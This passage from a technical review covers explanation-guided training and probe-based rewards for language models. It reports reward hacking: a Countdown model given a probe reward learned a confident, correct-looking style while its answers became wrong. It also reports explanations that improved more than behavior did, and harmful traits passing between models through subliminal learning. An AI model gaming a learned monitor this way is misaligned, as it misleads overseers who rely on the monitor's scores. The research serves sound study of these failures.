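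The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined. The combination helped with some of the colored squares but often caused a larger drop in accuracy on images that kept the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues tuned the strength of each objective separately and reused those values in the combination, so tuning them jointly might have worked better. Their results differ from those of Ying and colleagues, whose alignment objective alone added 4.8 points. One possible reason is that the question-answering models receive a picture already divided into objects, so a cue picks out whole objects instead of pixels.

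### Measuring what the network relies on

Higher accuracy with random cues doesn't prove that a network relies less on the shortcut, since it may just have become better at recognizing clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore tested each network on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the cue, each against a plain average background. (For the background shortcut, they kept the photograph and filled in the area where the clothing had been.) The foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

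Φ = accuracy with only the clothing − accuracy with only the shortcut

A network that scores 40 percent on clothing alone and 90 percent on the cue alone has a preference for clothing of 40 − 90 = −50 points. If training changes these scores to 70 and 30 percent, the preference becomes +40. The preference can mislead when both accuracies fall. If they drop from 60 and 50 percent to 40 and 10 percent, the preference rises from 10 to 30 points, although the network has become worse at recognizing clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore report both accuracies, and they found that the uncertainty objective sometimes lowered both.

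Trained on labels alone, the ResNet18 did better on the colored square than on the clothing at every shortcut strength, even when the square matched the label in only half of the training images. For backgrounds and color casts, it favored the clothing when the correlation was weak and shifted toward the shortcut as the correlation grew. Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift toward the clothing, mainly for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. It also improved accuracy most in these cases, which supports the view that the network had changed which features it used.

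Masking doesn't remove color casts because they cover the clothing as well as the background. Cutting out a shirt removes a colored square in the corner but leaves the shirt's tint, from which the network can still learn the class. Penalizing attributions outside the mask has the same weakness. A network that uses the tint in the shirt's pixels can have all of its attribution inside the outline, so the invariance loss is zero even though the network relies entirely on the shortcut. In the experiment, sufficiency helped less, and less consistently, with color casts, and none of the other objectives reliably made up for it.

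### When explanations move further than behavior

Dembinsky and colleagues also checked the trained networks with six attribution methods. Plausibility improved most clearly under the three gradient-based methods, which are closely related to the signal used in training. The gains were weaker and less consistent under the other three, which alter parts of the image and record the effect on the output. As with the film reviews, the explanations improved most where the loss had acted on them.

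To measure faithfulness, they removed pixels in two orders, starting with either the most or the least highlighted. Let M_i be 1 if the network's answer is still the same after step i of removing the most highlighted pixels, and 0 otherwise. L_i is the equivalent for the least highlighted. The score over n steps is

Σᵢ (L_i − M_i) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

A faithful map scores high because removing its brightest pixels soon changes the model's answer, while removing its darkest ones does not. Early steps count most, so with 20 steps, the tenth has about a sixth of the weight of the first.

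A colored square matched the label in 95 percent of training images. After training with all four objectives, the ResNet18 was more accurate on images with random squares and on clothing alone, and less accurate on squares alone. Its maps also moved substantially toward the clothing. The training had worked by each of these measures, but the faithfulness score fell for the attribution methods.

Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the explanations changed more than the behavior did. Before the training, the network relied on the square and its maps highlighted the square, so the maps were implausible but faithful. Afterwards, the network still responded somewhat to the square, but the maps emphasized the clothing more than the network's remaining sensitivities justified. The researchers describe this as a case of Goodhart's law in which the target was agreement with the mask.

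The fall in the score doesn't by itself prove this. With strongly correlated backgrounds, sufficiency also lowered the score for all six methods, even though it puts no loss on the maps. The score could also fall because the network responds differently to missing pixels, and sufficiency was part of the combined training. The main comparison is stronger evidence for the gap, because constraining attributions improved the maps much more reliably than it improved accuracy or foreground preference.

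### When the mask reflects the cause

Dembinsky and colleagues allow that constraining attributions can work when the mask follows from how the data arise, and they cite research on metal fatigue as an example. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find crack tips from measurements of how a metal surface had moved. Fracture mechanics predicts the stress around a crack tip, so they could calculate a target for the attributions instead of having someone draw it.

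One target marked every point above a stress threshold, and another faded with the stress. For comparison, some networks were trained toward deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image. Each value in the table is an average over ten networks. Reliability is the share of images, taken from a different experiment than the training data, in which the network marked exactly one connected region. The faithfulness error is measured by deleting the highlighted parts of the input, and lower is better.

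| Attribution target | Validation loss | Reliability | Faithfulness error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Stress above a threshold | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Graded stress | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Fading from two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52, 0.55 |

The thresholded target improved the predictions, their reliability and the faithfulness of the explanations. But physical grounding alone was not enough, because the graded version of the same stress field gave the lowest reliability of all, with large differences between runs. Reliability is also a limited measure, since a single region in the wrong place counts as a success.

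The misleading targets did not worsen the validation loss. Talies and colleagues suggest that any target away from the crack steered the networks away from measurement noise along the crack's path. Random cues in question answering gave a similar result, where a wrong target also appeared to help. But here the correct targets gave a lower validation loss than the misleading ones, and only the correct targets made explanations more faithful.

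A better loss may also narrow the gap between explanations and behavior. Dembinsky and colleagues constrained gradients only at the training images, while Ghitu and colleagues penalized gradients throughout a neighborhood. Ghitu and colleagues measured behavior on real photographs by disturbing the relevant and irrelevant parts and comparing the effects. Higher scores mean greater relative sensitivity to the relevant parts. Ordinary training scored 48.5, the plain gradient penalty scored 51.6, and the neighborhood version scored 68.5 with no loss of accuracy.

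Planted shortcuts simplify real ones in ways that could favor either side. A colored square is easy to mask exactly, unlike real confounders such as differences between hospital scanners. But a cue that matches the label 95 percent of the time gives every method a large error to correct, and many real datasets may offer less room for improvement.

Evidence from ordinary text datasets, with no planted cue, is mixed. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four language models on six datasets with a loss that directed attention to words marked as reasons for the label. This training sometimes improved performance on unfamiliar topics, notably for BERT, but the results were inconsistent across tasks and models.

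Kamp and colleagues also tested whether a developer could predict the benefit of training on the marked words. For each text, they compared the model's confidence in the correct label given the full text with its confidence given only the marked words. Similar confidence in the two cases did not predict that training on the marked words would improve classification, even though it indicates that those words are enough for the model to make its prediction.

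## Experiments in which one model's saliency maps train another

When explanation-guided training uses a teacher model's saliency maps instead of human annotations, the student model may learn to rely on whatever the teacher relies on. Most researchers who have tried this chose teachers they believed were free of a particular shortcut, so their results are better evidence about whether good behavior transfers than about whether errors do.

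### Penalizing what a clean teacher ignores

Zhang and colleagues used the decoy digits, 5,232 chest X-rays of children, and 8,260 knee X-rays labeled with five grades of osteoarthritis. They set aside 10 or 1 percent of the training images (1 percent is about 50 of the chest X-rays) and trained a teacher only on those. They added shortcuts to the remaining images. On the X-rays, these were text tags that revealed the label, such as "ABC" for a healthy chest and "XYZ" for pneumonia.

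The teacher then produced a mask for each tagged image. If E(i, j) is the size of its input gradient at a pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1 within the image, the mask is

M(i, j) = 1 if E(i, j) < τ, and 0 otherwise

The teacher had never seen a tag, so its gradients there should be small and the mask should cover the tag, along with other areas the teacher makes little use of. Convolutional layers roughly preserve the layout of an image, so the mask can be shrunk to fit the grid of any layer. Let A_l be layer l's activations added up over its channels, and M_l the shrunken mask. For L layers, the penalty is

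(1/L) Σ_l Σ_ij M_l(i, j) × A_l(i, j)

The student still receives the whole image, but responding to a masked area increases its loss. A ReLU unit that outputs zero also has a slope of zero, so if every unit that covers a pixel outputs zero, that pixel's gradient is zero too. The method therefore approximates the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues without computing second derivatives, and it trained three to five times as fast.

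To find out whether a student relied on the tags, Zhang and colleagues used a label-permutation test. Let C(x, y) be the clean image x with the tag for label y added. A network f does not rely on the tags if

f(C(x, y)) = f(C(x, y′))

where y′ is the label after a permutation, such as swapping "healthy" and "pneumonia". The two images differ only in the tag, so any change in the output must come from it. The test doesn't use heat maps, which means that a student can't pass it just by changing its explanations.

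The table gives results on images with permuted tags, using τ = 0.01 for the teachers' masks. Exact masks, which cover the planted tags, stand in for marks drawn by people. Chest results are F-scores (higher is better), and knee results are the average error in the grade (lower is better).

| Task and student | Labels only | Exact masks | 10% teacher | 1% teacher | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
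| Chest, DenseNet-121 | 0.426 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.302 |
| Chest, ResNet-18 | 0.711 | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.666 |
| Chest, VGG-16 | 0.717 | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.904 | 0.875 |
| Knee, DenseNet-121 | 1.650 | 0.623 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 1.590 |
| Knee, ResNet-18 | 1.641 | 0.607 | 1.009 | 1.153 | 1.148 |
| Knee, VGG-16 | 1.587 | 0.587 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 1.212 |

On the chest images, the teachers' masks worked almost as well as exact ones, and the teacher trained on about 50 images did as well as the one trained on ten times as many. On the knee images, the teachers' masks were much worse than exact ones. VGG-16 with masks from the 10 percent teacher had an error of 0.20 when the tags matched the labels and 0.89 when they didn't, so it still relied heavily on the tags. ResNet-18 was insensitive to the tags but graded knees poorly whether or not they matched the labels. Raising τ masks more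 of the image, which generally made results worse. DenseNet-121's error on knees rose from 0.76 to 1.05 as τ went from 0.01 to 0.1.

The digit results are less informative. Accuracy with permuted squares was 82 percent for training on labels only, 98 percent with exact masks and 97 percent with either teacher. Random masks reached 96 percent, so the improvement had little to do with the teacher.

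Some students did far better than their teachers. The 1 percent teacher had an F-score of 0.67 on chest images, while its students scored 0.90 to 0.94. On knees, the same teacher's error was 1.23, barely below the 1.25 at which several failed students settled, but a DenseNet-121 student trained with its masks reached 0.78. This is possible because a mask shows only where the teacher doesn't respond, and the student learns the task from the labels. Training students to match the same teacher's outputs on chest images worked less well. Two of the three students scored 0.70 and 0.73 with permuted tags, close to the teacher's score, and the third learned to use the tags.

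These results required some knowledge of the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by checking validation images with permuted tags, which a developer who didn't know about the tags couldn't do. The teacher's data were also clean only in that they lacked the planted tags. Real X-rays often carry text markers of their own.

### If the teacher relied on the tags

Zhang and colleagues did not train a teacher on tagged images, but their formulas indicate what would happen. A teacher that relied on the tags would have large gradients at the tags, so the mask would leave them out and instead cover lung tissue that the teacher used little. The student would then be penalized for responding to signs of disease but not for responding to the tags, as in the two-feature example when the mask covers the real cue.

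Scaling the gradients would make this worse. Each map runs from 0 to 1, so a very strong response to the tag lowers every other value. If the gradient at the tag were 200 times the gradient over the lungs, the lungs would score 0.005, and a threshold of 0.01 would mask them completely.

Random masks are the experiment's closest comparison, but they are milder because they cover the tag as often as any other area. With DenseNet-121 on chest images, they led to a lower score than training on labels only, although the scores varied too much between runs to be evidence of harm. In both cases the student scored 0.99 when the tags matched the labels, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure.

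Running the permutation test on the teacher first would expose this problem if the developer knew which cue to permute. The test would miss an unnoticed shortcut present in both the small "clean" set and the rest of the data.

### Spreading a few human marks over many images

A teacher can also learn from people where to look and then mark images that no one has annotated. Crum, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching AI to Teach*, did this for the task of telling photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. Their teachers trained on 1,821 faces on which people had highlighted the regions that helped them decide. The students trained on a set six times larger, with the teacher's heat maps in place of human marks. For each image, the loss was

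(1 − α) × ‖teacher's map − student's map‖ − α × log p(correct label)

The best face students used α = 0.01, which puts nearly all the nominal weight on the maps. Crum and colleagues repeated the experiment on images of real and fake irises, where the fakes included printed photographs and patterned contact lenses. In this experiment, the students' set had 764 images and the teachers' had 765. The table compares the students' AUC with that of two baselines, one trained on the small set with human marks and the other on the students' set with labels only.

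| Task and network | Small set, human marks | Students' set, labels only | Students' set, teacher's maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, DenseNet | 0.633 | 0.629 | 0.767 |
| Faces, ResNet | 0.612 | 0.555 | 0.718 |
| Faces, Xception | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.743 |
| Faces, Inception | 0.679 | 0.610 | 0.746 |
| Irises, DenseNet | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| Irises, ResNet | 0.854 | 0.905 | 0.920 |
| Irises, Xception | 0.852 | 0.948 | 0.952 |
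| Irises, Inception | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.947 |

The students beat both baselines in every row, though only slightly for Xception. The comparison somewhat favors the students, because Crum and colleagues picked the best face teacher by how its students had scored on the test images. The number of images marked by humans also seems to matter. In a single run on irises, a DenseNet student whose teacher had learned from 100 marked images scored 0.905, below both baselines.

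Some of the benefit did not depend on human marks. Crum and colleagues also trained teachers on the small face set with labels only and used their heat maps in the same way. For three of the four networks, students of these teachers did better than the baseline trained on labels only. Adding human marks raised the score by between 0.03 and 0.11 for three networks and lowered it slightly for Inception.

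The study's closest test of whether students inherit a teacher's flaws involved the Inception teacher. Crum and colleagues had selected each teacher for the highest AUC on validation images, but the Inception teacher's maps missed important parts of the face. Replacing a DenseNet teacher's maps with these lowered the AUC of DenseNet students from 0.70 to 0.56 and that of Xception students from 0.72 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. On irises, changing the teacher altered the results by only about 0.02. Poor maps from an apparently good teacher can therefore do serious damage, at least on one task. The experiment doesn't establish whether the students copied the teacher's wrong cues or trained badly on maps they couldn't match. The worst teacher's heat maps were also made differently from the best one's, by hiding random parts of the image and recording the effect on the output.

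A later experiment casts doubt on how much the content of the maps matters. Crum, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, trained ResNet50 models with the same type of loss but reversed the human maps, so the loss pushed the models toward regions that people had not marked. AUC went from 0.886 to 0.888 on irises, from 0.531 to 0.525 on faces and from 0.840 to 0.836 on chest X-rays. All three changes are smaller than the variation between runs. This resembles the result for irrelevant cues in visual question answering, where having a target helped regardless of which regions it marked. The experiment used human maps and one network design, so it doesn't refute the finding about the Inception teacher.

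### Training on explanations alone

Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, went further and trained most of their students without any classification loss. Distillation usually means training a student to match its teacher's outputs. Here, the student matched the teacher's heat maps, g_T, with its own, g_S, by minimizing

‖g_T − g_S‖₁ / √(‖g_T‖₁ × ‖g_S‖₁)

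where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. They averaged this over several resolutions, because coarse maps are easier to match than noisy detailed ones. Half the time the maps explained the class the teacher considered most likely, and otherwise they explained another class, so that the student would also learn why the teacher rejected an answer.

They preferred maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a class score and works backward through the network, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In its simplest form, for a ReLU network without constant terms, pixel i receives xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, and these values add up to the score S. The map therefore contains the teacher's class score as well as each pixel's contribution to it, which helps explain how a student can learn to classify from maps alone.

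Every training image contained a shortcut, and the three teachers avoided it in different ways:

- For digits whose color always matched the number, the teacher trained on randomly colored digits.
- For two breeds of dog, each wearing its own kind of tie, the teacher was CLIP, which needed no training on these pictures.
- For objects pasted onto matching scenes, the teacher saw each image with its background replaced by random noise, while the student saw the original.

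Each cell gives accuracy first with the shortcut as in training and then with the shortcut reassigned to mislead the model.

| Training signal | Colored digits (%) | Dogs with ties (%) | Objects on scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100, 0.2 | 92, 62 | 73, 10 |
| Teacher's outputs | 100, 87 | 86, 75 | 85, 52 |
| Teacher's Grad-CAM maps | – | 70, 66 | 67, 24 |
| Teacher's LRP maps | 99, 98 | 79, 77 | 74, 69 |
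| Teacher itself | 99, 99 | 96, 96 | 71, 71 |

On digits and objects, students trained on LRP maps performed nearly as well as their teachers, even though every image they were trained on contained the shortcut. This is good evidence that training on heat maps can teach a student to ignore a cue its teacher ignores. The results on dogs are weaker evidence because Bassi and colleagues also trained the last layer on CLIP's predictions. The dog scores are also consistent with a test set of only about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

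The choice of map mattered as much as the choice of teacher. With Grad-CAM, accuracy on objects fell to 24 percent when the scenes were misleading. Grad-CAM describes the last convolutional layer but not how earlier layers produced it. Bassi and colleagues note that those earlier layers can learn to move information from one part of the image to another. A student can then match a map centered on the object while still using the background.

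The loss is zero whenever the two maps agree, whatever they highlight. If the digit teacher had learned to rely on color, matching its maps would have rewarded the student for doing the same. Bassi and colleagues did not test this, but they did show that a teacher can be reliable on only a narrow range of images. Their object teacher's accuracy fell to about 15 percent on images with their ordinary backgrounds.

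### Inheriting the quirks of a map

In the clearest example of unintended inheritance, a student model picked up a harmless quirk from its teacher. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, added 1 − cos(E_T, E_S) to the usual distillation loss, where E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's explanations and cos is cosine similarity. One experiment paired a convolutional teacher with a vision transformer student. The transformer cuts an image into 16 × 16 pixel blocks, so when the image shifts sideways, its explanations change and then return to nearly the same pattern every 16 pixels. The convolutional network's explanations repeat every 4 pixels. After the transformer learned to match the teacher's explanations, its own also repeated every 4 pixels.

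Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then tried a version that needed less computation. They computed each explanation once, stored it, and cropped or flipped it along with the image. The stored maps therefore moved exactly with the image, unlike maps the teacher computes anew for each altered image. Students trained on the stored maps gave explanations that also moved almost exactly with the image, a property they acquired from the storage procedure rather than the teacher. The property was useful here, but an engineer who examined only the teacher would not have predicted it.

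Properties deliberately taught to a teacher also transferred to its students. One teacher had learned to keep its attributions inside the boxes around objects, and 76 percent of its attribution fell there. A student that matched only the teacher's outputs reached 60 percent, and one that also matched its explanations reached 71 percent. The student's F1 score rose from 60.1 to 67.6. On ImageNet, matching explanations raised a standard student's accuracy from 49.8 to 54.9 percent when it had 50 images per class, but made no difference with the full training set. A teacher's explanations therefore seem to matter most when the student has little other information.

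### When the student's own data contain the shortcut

A student model can learn to rely on the background of an image even when its teacher was trained to focus on the object. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image, using a teacher that earlier training had guided toward the bird. On test images with the opposite backgrounds, four kinds of student trained to match the teacher's outputs were right 21 to 28 percent of the time. Training them to match its explanations as well raised this to between 32 and 38 percent. Guessing between the two classes would score 50 percent, so all four were still following the background more often than the bird.

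The teacher also misclassified some of these images. The ConvNeXt student trained on the teacher's outputs alone scored 20.5 percent and agreed with the teacher on 55.5 percent of the images. The teacher's accuracy can exceed the student's by at most the 44.5 percent on which they disagreed, so the teacher was right on at most 65 percent. Some of the students' errors match the teacher's, but they could equally have come from the students' own training images.

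In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) trained students on the outputs of three ImageNet models. These teachers recognized five kinds of wading bird with at least 97 percent accuracy, even with a random handwritten digit in the corner of the picture, so the students' errors clearly did not come from them. Without digits, the students scored about 91 percent. When every training image had a digit that corresponded to the kind of bird, they scored 46, 32 and 24 percent on pictures with random digits, where guessing would give 20.

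The students' error came from the images, not from the teachers, whose answers were correct. If the digit always matches the bird, a student that relies on the digit can produce the same outputs as its teacher on every training picture, so the loss can't distinguish between them.

Chormai and colleagues also had students match the teacher's attention maps at four layers, which barely helped, with scores of 52, 29 and 24 percent. These maps record where a layer is active, but a model can be active at a location without using the information there. In networks trained on clean chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues found that the most active quarter of positions covered 60 to 97 percent of the tag area in the first three layers they examined, but 6 to 20 percent in the last. Copying the early maps would teach a student to respond to the tag.

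SubDistill finds the parts of the teacher's activations most relevant to the task and trains the student to match those. It did much better, at 86, 67 and 58 percent, but this is still a large loss for two of the three students. Chormai and colleagues tuned all these methods on images with random digits, an advantage that a developer might lack.

Similar losses occur when researchers have trained the teacher to resist shortcuts. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested eight ways of doing this on language and image models of several sizes, then trained students on the teachers' outputs. The students usually depended on shortcuts more than their teachers did. On examples where the shortcut fails, their scores differed from the teachers' by 7.3 points on average. Larger teachers did not reliably help, and students did best when they were close to the teacher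 in size. Training both models on better-balanced or filtered data reduced the difference to 5.4 points, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5. Cheng and colleagues did not train students on attributions, so their results show only how easily resistance to shortcuts is lost when students learn from outputs alone.

### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, the teacher's signal concerned the task the student was learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that traits can also pass through data that seem unrelated to them. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy acquired the trait. Students also picked up harmful behavior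 from a teacher trained to behave harmfully. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with parameters θ₀, and the teacher's training moves it a small distance d, to θ₀ + d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by η JᵀJd, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

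d · (η JᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step. The argument fails for models with different starting points because J differs between them.

Cloud and colleagues did not use attributions, so their finding applies to saliency maps only by analogy. The calculation would still hold if J described how a heat map changes with the parameters, because a heat map is also computed from them. A student matching its teacher's maps might then pick up traits that no map displays. The required starting point is not unusual. In Crum, Boyd and colleagues' experiments, teachers and students of the same design began from the same ImageNet weights. But the calculation covers only one small step, not a full training run, and testing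 the idea would require a teacher with a known trait that its heat maps don't show.

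## Experiments that train language models on signals from their internals

Checking a long factual answer is slow because it takes a person or a strong language model with a search engine. A probe on a model's activations takes far less compute to run, so several groups have used probes to reward language models or to choose their training data. One project reduced false claims in long answers this way, but in another, a model learned to write wrong arithmetic in a confident style.

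### From Gemini's labels to a reward

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire began with about 21,000 questions that call for detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and people's lives. Gemma wrote four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed every checkable claim in the answers and looked each one up on the web twice. It labeled about 5 million claims, of which 65 percent were supported, 23 percent unsupported and 12 percent undecided, meaning the two checks disagreed.

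Gemma then received its unsupported claims again, with a note that a grader had flagged them, and chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Gemini graded about 660,000 of the retractions and corrections. It accepted 69 percent of the retractions but only 15 percent of the corrections, most of which did not address the error.

The researchers then trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's judgments:

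- The localization probe finds the claims in an answer.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe grades corrections.
- The retraction probe grades retractions.

These probes use attention to combine information from many words, so they are more flexible than a linear probe.

During reinforcement learning, Gemma wrote new answers, and the classification probe flagged claims with at least a 70 percent probability of being false. Gemma made several attempts to deal with each flagged claim, and each attempt earned a reward:

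- −0.2 if it was illegible, badly formatted or too long
- 0 if it was too vague or did something other than what it announced
- otherwise, the score from the correction or retraction probe, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95

Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65 and adjusted it during training to keep corrections at about 60 percent of the total. A copy of the original Gemma judged whether each attempt was legible and specific.

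Because the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma throughout, the trained model could raise its score only by changing its text.

### Where the 58 percent came from

Prasad and colleagues tested the result on 999 new questions. Whenever the classification probe flagged a claim, Gemma wrote 32 candidate fixes. A majority vote decided whether to correct or retract the claim, and the probes picked the best candidate of that kind. The chosen fix went into the answer, and Gemma continued writing from there. Gemini counted the false claims. The table shows averages over three runs.

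| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, no fixes inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained Gemma, fixes inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that the fixes resolved or damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 points come from the effect of inserted fixes on the rest of the answer. Once Gemma has corrected an early error, it is less likely to build on it, and the correction may also make it more cautious. Much of this effect doesn't depend on the training. Prasad and colleagues report in their summary that inserting fixes from the original Gemma achieved 24.9 points in the same way.

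The last 13 points are a net figure. The fixes resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but also changed or withdrew about 0.9 true ones. When the researchers recorded the fixes separately instead of inserting them, the total reduction was 31 percent.

At test time, the classification probe read the trained model's activations. With fixes inserted, its precision was 0.85 (85 percent of the claims it flagged were false) and its recall was 0.56 (it flagged 56 percent of the false claims). Without fixes, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61. Of the errors the probe caught, Gemma corrected 22 percent and properly retracted 36 percent.

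### Cost and side effects

Using Gemini to grade every attempt in the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064, based on 32,768 attempts per step at $35 per thousand web searches. Computing the rewards with probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, so labeling took about 1.7 million requests, including the graded fixes. At the same price per request, they would cost roughly $58,000. A developer pays this only once, but counting it against a single training run would reduce the saving to a factor of five or six.

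Prasad and colleagues also looked for side effects. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, except on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison with Gemini as the judge, the trained model's answers won 50.9 percent of the time.

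The correction and retraction probes chose about equally good fixes whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. This suggests that they too remained useful after training, although Prasad and colleagues call the result "only a first data point".

One side effect appeared in about 3 percent of answers with inserted fixes. In an answer about a real US court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

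### How a Gemini error could reach the trained model

Suppose Gemini often marks true claims about an obscure subject as unsupported because the evidence is hard to find online. Checking each claim twice removes occasional errors, but this error would occur in both checks. The classification probe trained on these labels would learn to flag similar claims, and Gemma would then have to choose how to handle the flagged claims.

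Before training, when the probe flagged a true claim by mistake, Gemma kept the claim 29 to 44 percent of the time. After training, it kept almost no flagged claims, probably because it was rewarded for correcting or retracting them. The original Gemma often caught the probe's mistakes, but the trained model turns nearly every false alarm into an error in the answer.

Errors in Gemini's grading of corrections could also spread. If Gemini tends to accept plausible corrections that contain details it can't verify, the correction probe will learn to give them high scores. Reinforcement learning would then make such corrections more common.

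Gemini also graded the final test, using the same prompts and tools. It would probably mark the same true claims as unsupported and count their removal as an improvement, so the 58 percent figure depends on Gemini's accuracy. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, including claims and graded fixes, but don't give an error rate.

In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the trained model made more false claims. They attribute this to Gemma's difficulty in telling good fixes from bad ones. The experiment was too expensive to repeat with the final method, but a related comparison supports the explanation. When the original Gemma wrote 256 candidate fixes for each flagged claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34 percent of the errors caught, while choosing by Gemma's written grades resolved 22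 percent.

### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small student study from a Stanford course, had a very different result. It used Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and a program can check every answer exactly. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on rewards from this checker, then fitted a linear probe to its activations to predict whether its answer would be correct.

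The probe had an AUC of 0.98, and using it to choose among 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy from 55 to 67 percent. But when the probe's score was the only reward, accuracy fell sharply.

| Starting model | Probe score, start and end | Accuracy, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained with the checker | 0.45, 0.99 | 57%, 32% |
| Not yet trained with the checker | 0.47, 0.99 | 30%, 17% |

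In the first run, accuracy began to fall after about 20 steps. A developer who saw only the probe's score would have thought the model was nearly perfect.

In the answers used to train the probe, correct ones more often contained phrases such as "step by step" and "the answer is". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such stylistic markers. In the model trained with the checker, 15 percent of responses had at least three markers, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run with the probe as reward, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one response, the model used all four numbers correctly and wrote a neat solution, but got 84 instead of 25.

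The probe relied partly on good style as a shortcut for detecting correctness. This did little harm when the probe was used to choose among ordinary answers, because good style was a useful sign of correctness in them. Training then produced answers in which it no longer was. A high AUC on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that a probe will remain accurate once a model is trained to raise the probe's score.

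Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent with the checker's score alone, but the difference was not significant in the more cautious analysis. This remedy needs a reliable checker, which developers lack for the open-ended tasks where they want to use a probe.

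Several differences could explain why Prasad and colleagues' probes held up better. Gemma is 24 times larger than the Countdown model, and its probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded fixes. Separate judgments of legibility and specificity also ruled out some ways of gaming the reward. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most.

### Frozen and updated probes

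The two projects also applied their probes to different models. Let y be the text that the trained model writes, θ₀ the original model's parameters, θ the trained model's current parameters and h the activations that the probe reads. The score is then one of

frozen: s = probe(h(y; θ₀))

updated: s = probe(h(y; θ))

If the probed model is frozen, training can change the score only by changing the text y, but if the model is updated, training can also change how it represents the same text. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe their reference model as frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest version of the trained model each round, so the probe was effectively applied to an updated model.

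A permanently frozen copy might not have prevented the failure, because the stock phrases were in the text and a frozen model would have processed them too. Freezing makes it harder for a model to obscure what its activations represent, but the model can still learn to produce text that the probe misjudges.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested both arrangements on Gemma-3-1B. They had the model respond to toxic online comments, labeled the responses with an existing text classifier, and trained each linear probe on 500 examples to predict these labels.

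In one method, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to favor the less toxic response of each pair. The probe read only the original model, before training. For comparison, the text classifier picked the responses instead.

The other method continued ordinary training on toxic comments, with a penalty on the probe's output:

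text prediction loss + λ × probe(h)

Here h comes from the model being trained, so the gradient passes through the probe and directly changes the activations it reads. The table gives the toxicity of the final model's responses and the AUC of three sets of probes. Held-out probes were not used to train the model, and retrained probes were trained on the final model's activations.

| Training method | Toxic responses (%) | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
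|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, one-probe penalty | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, ten-probe penalty | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

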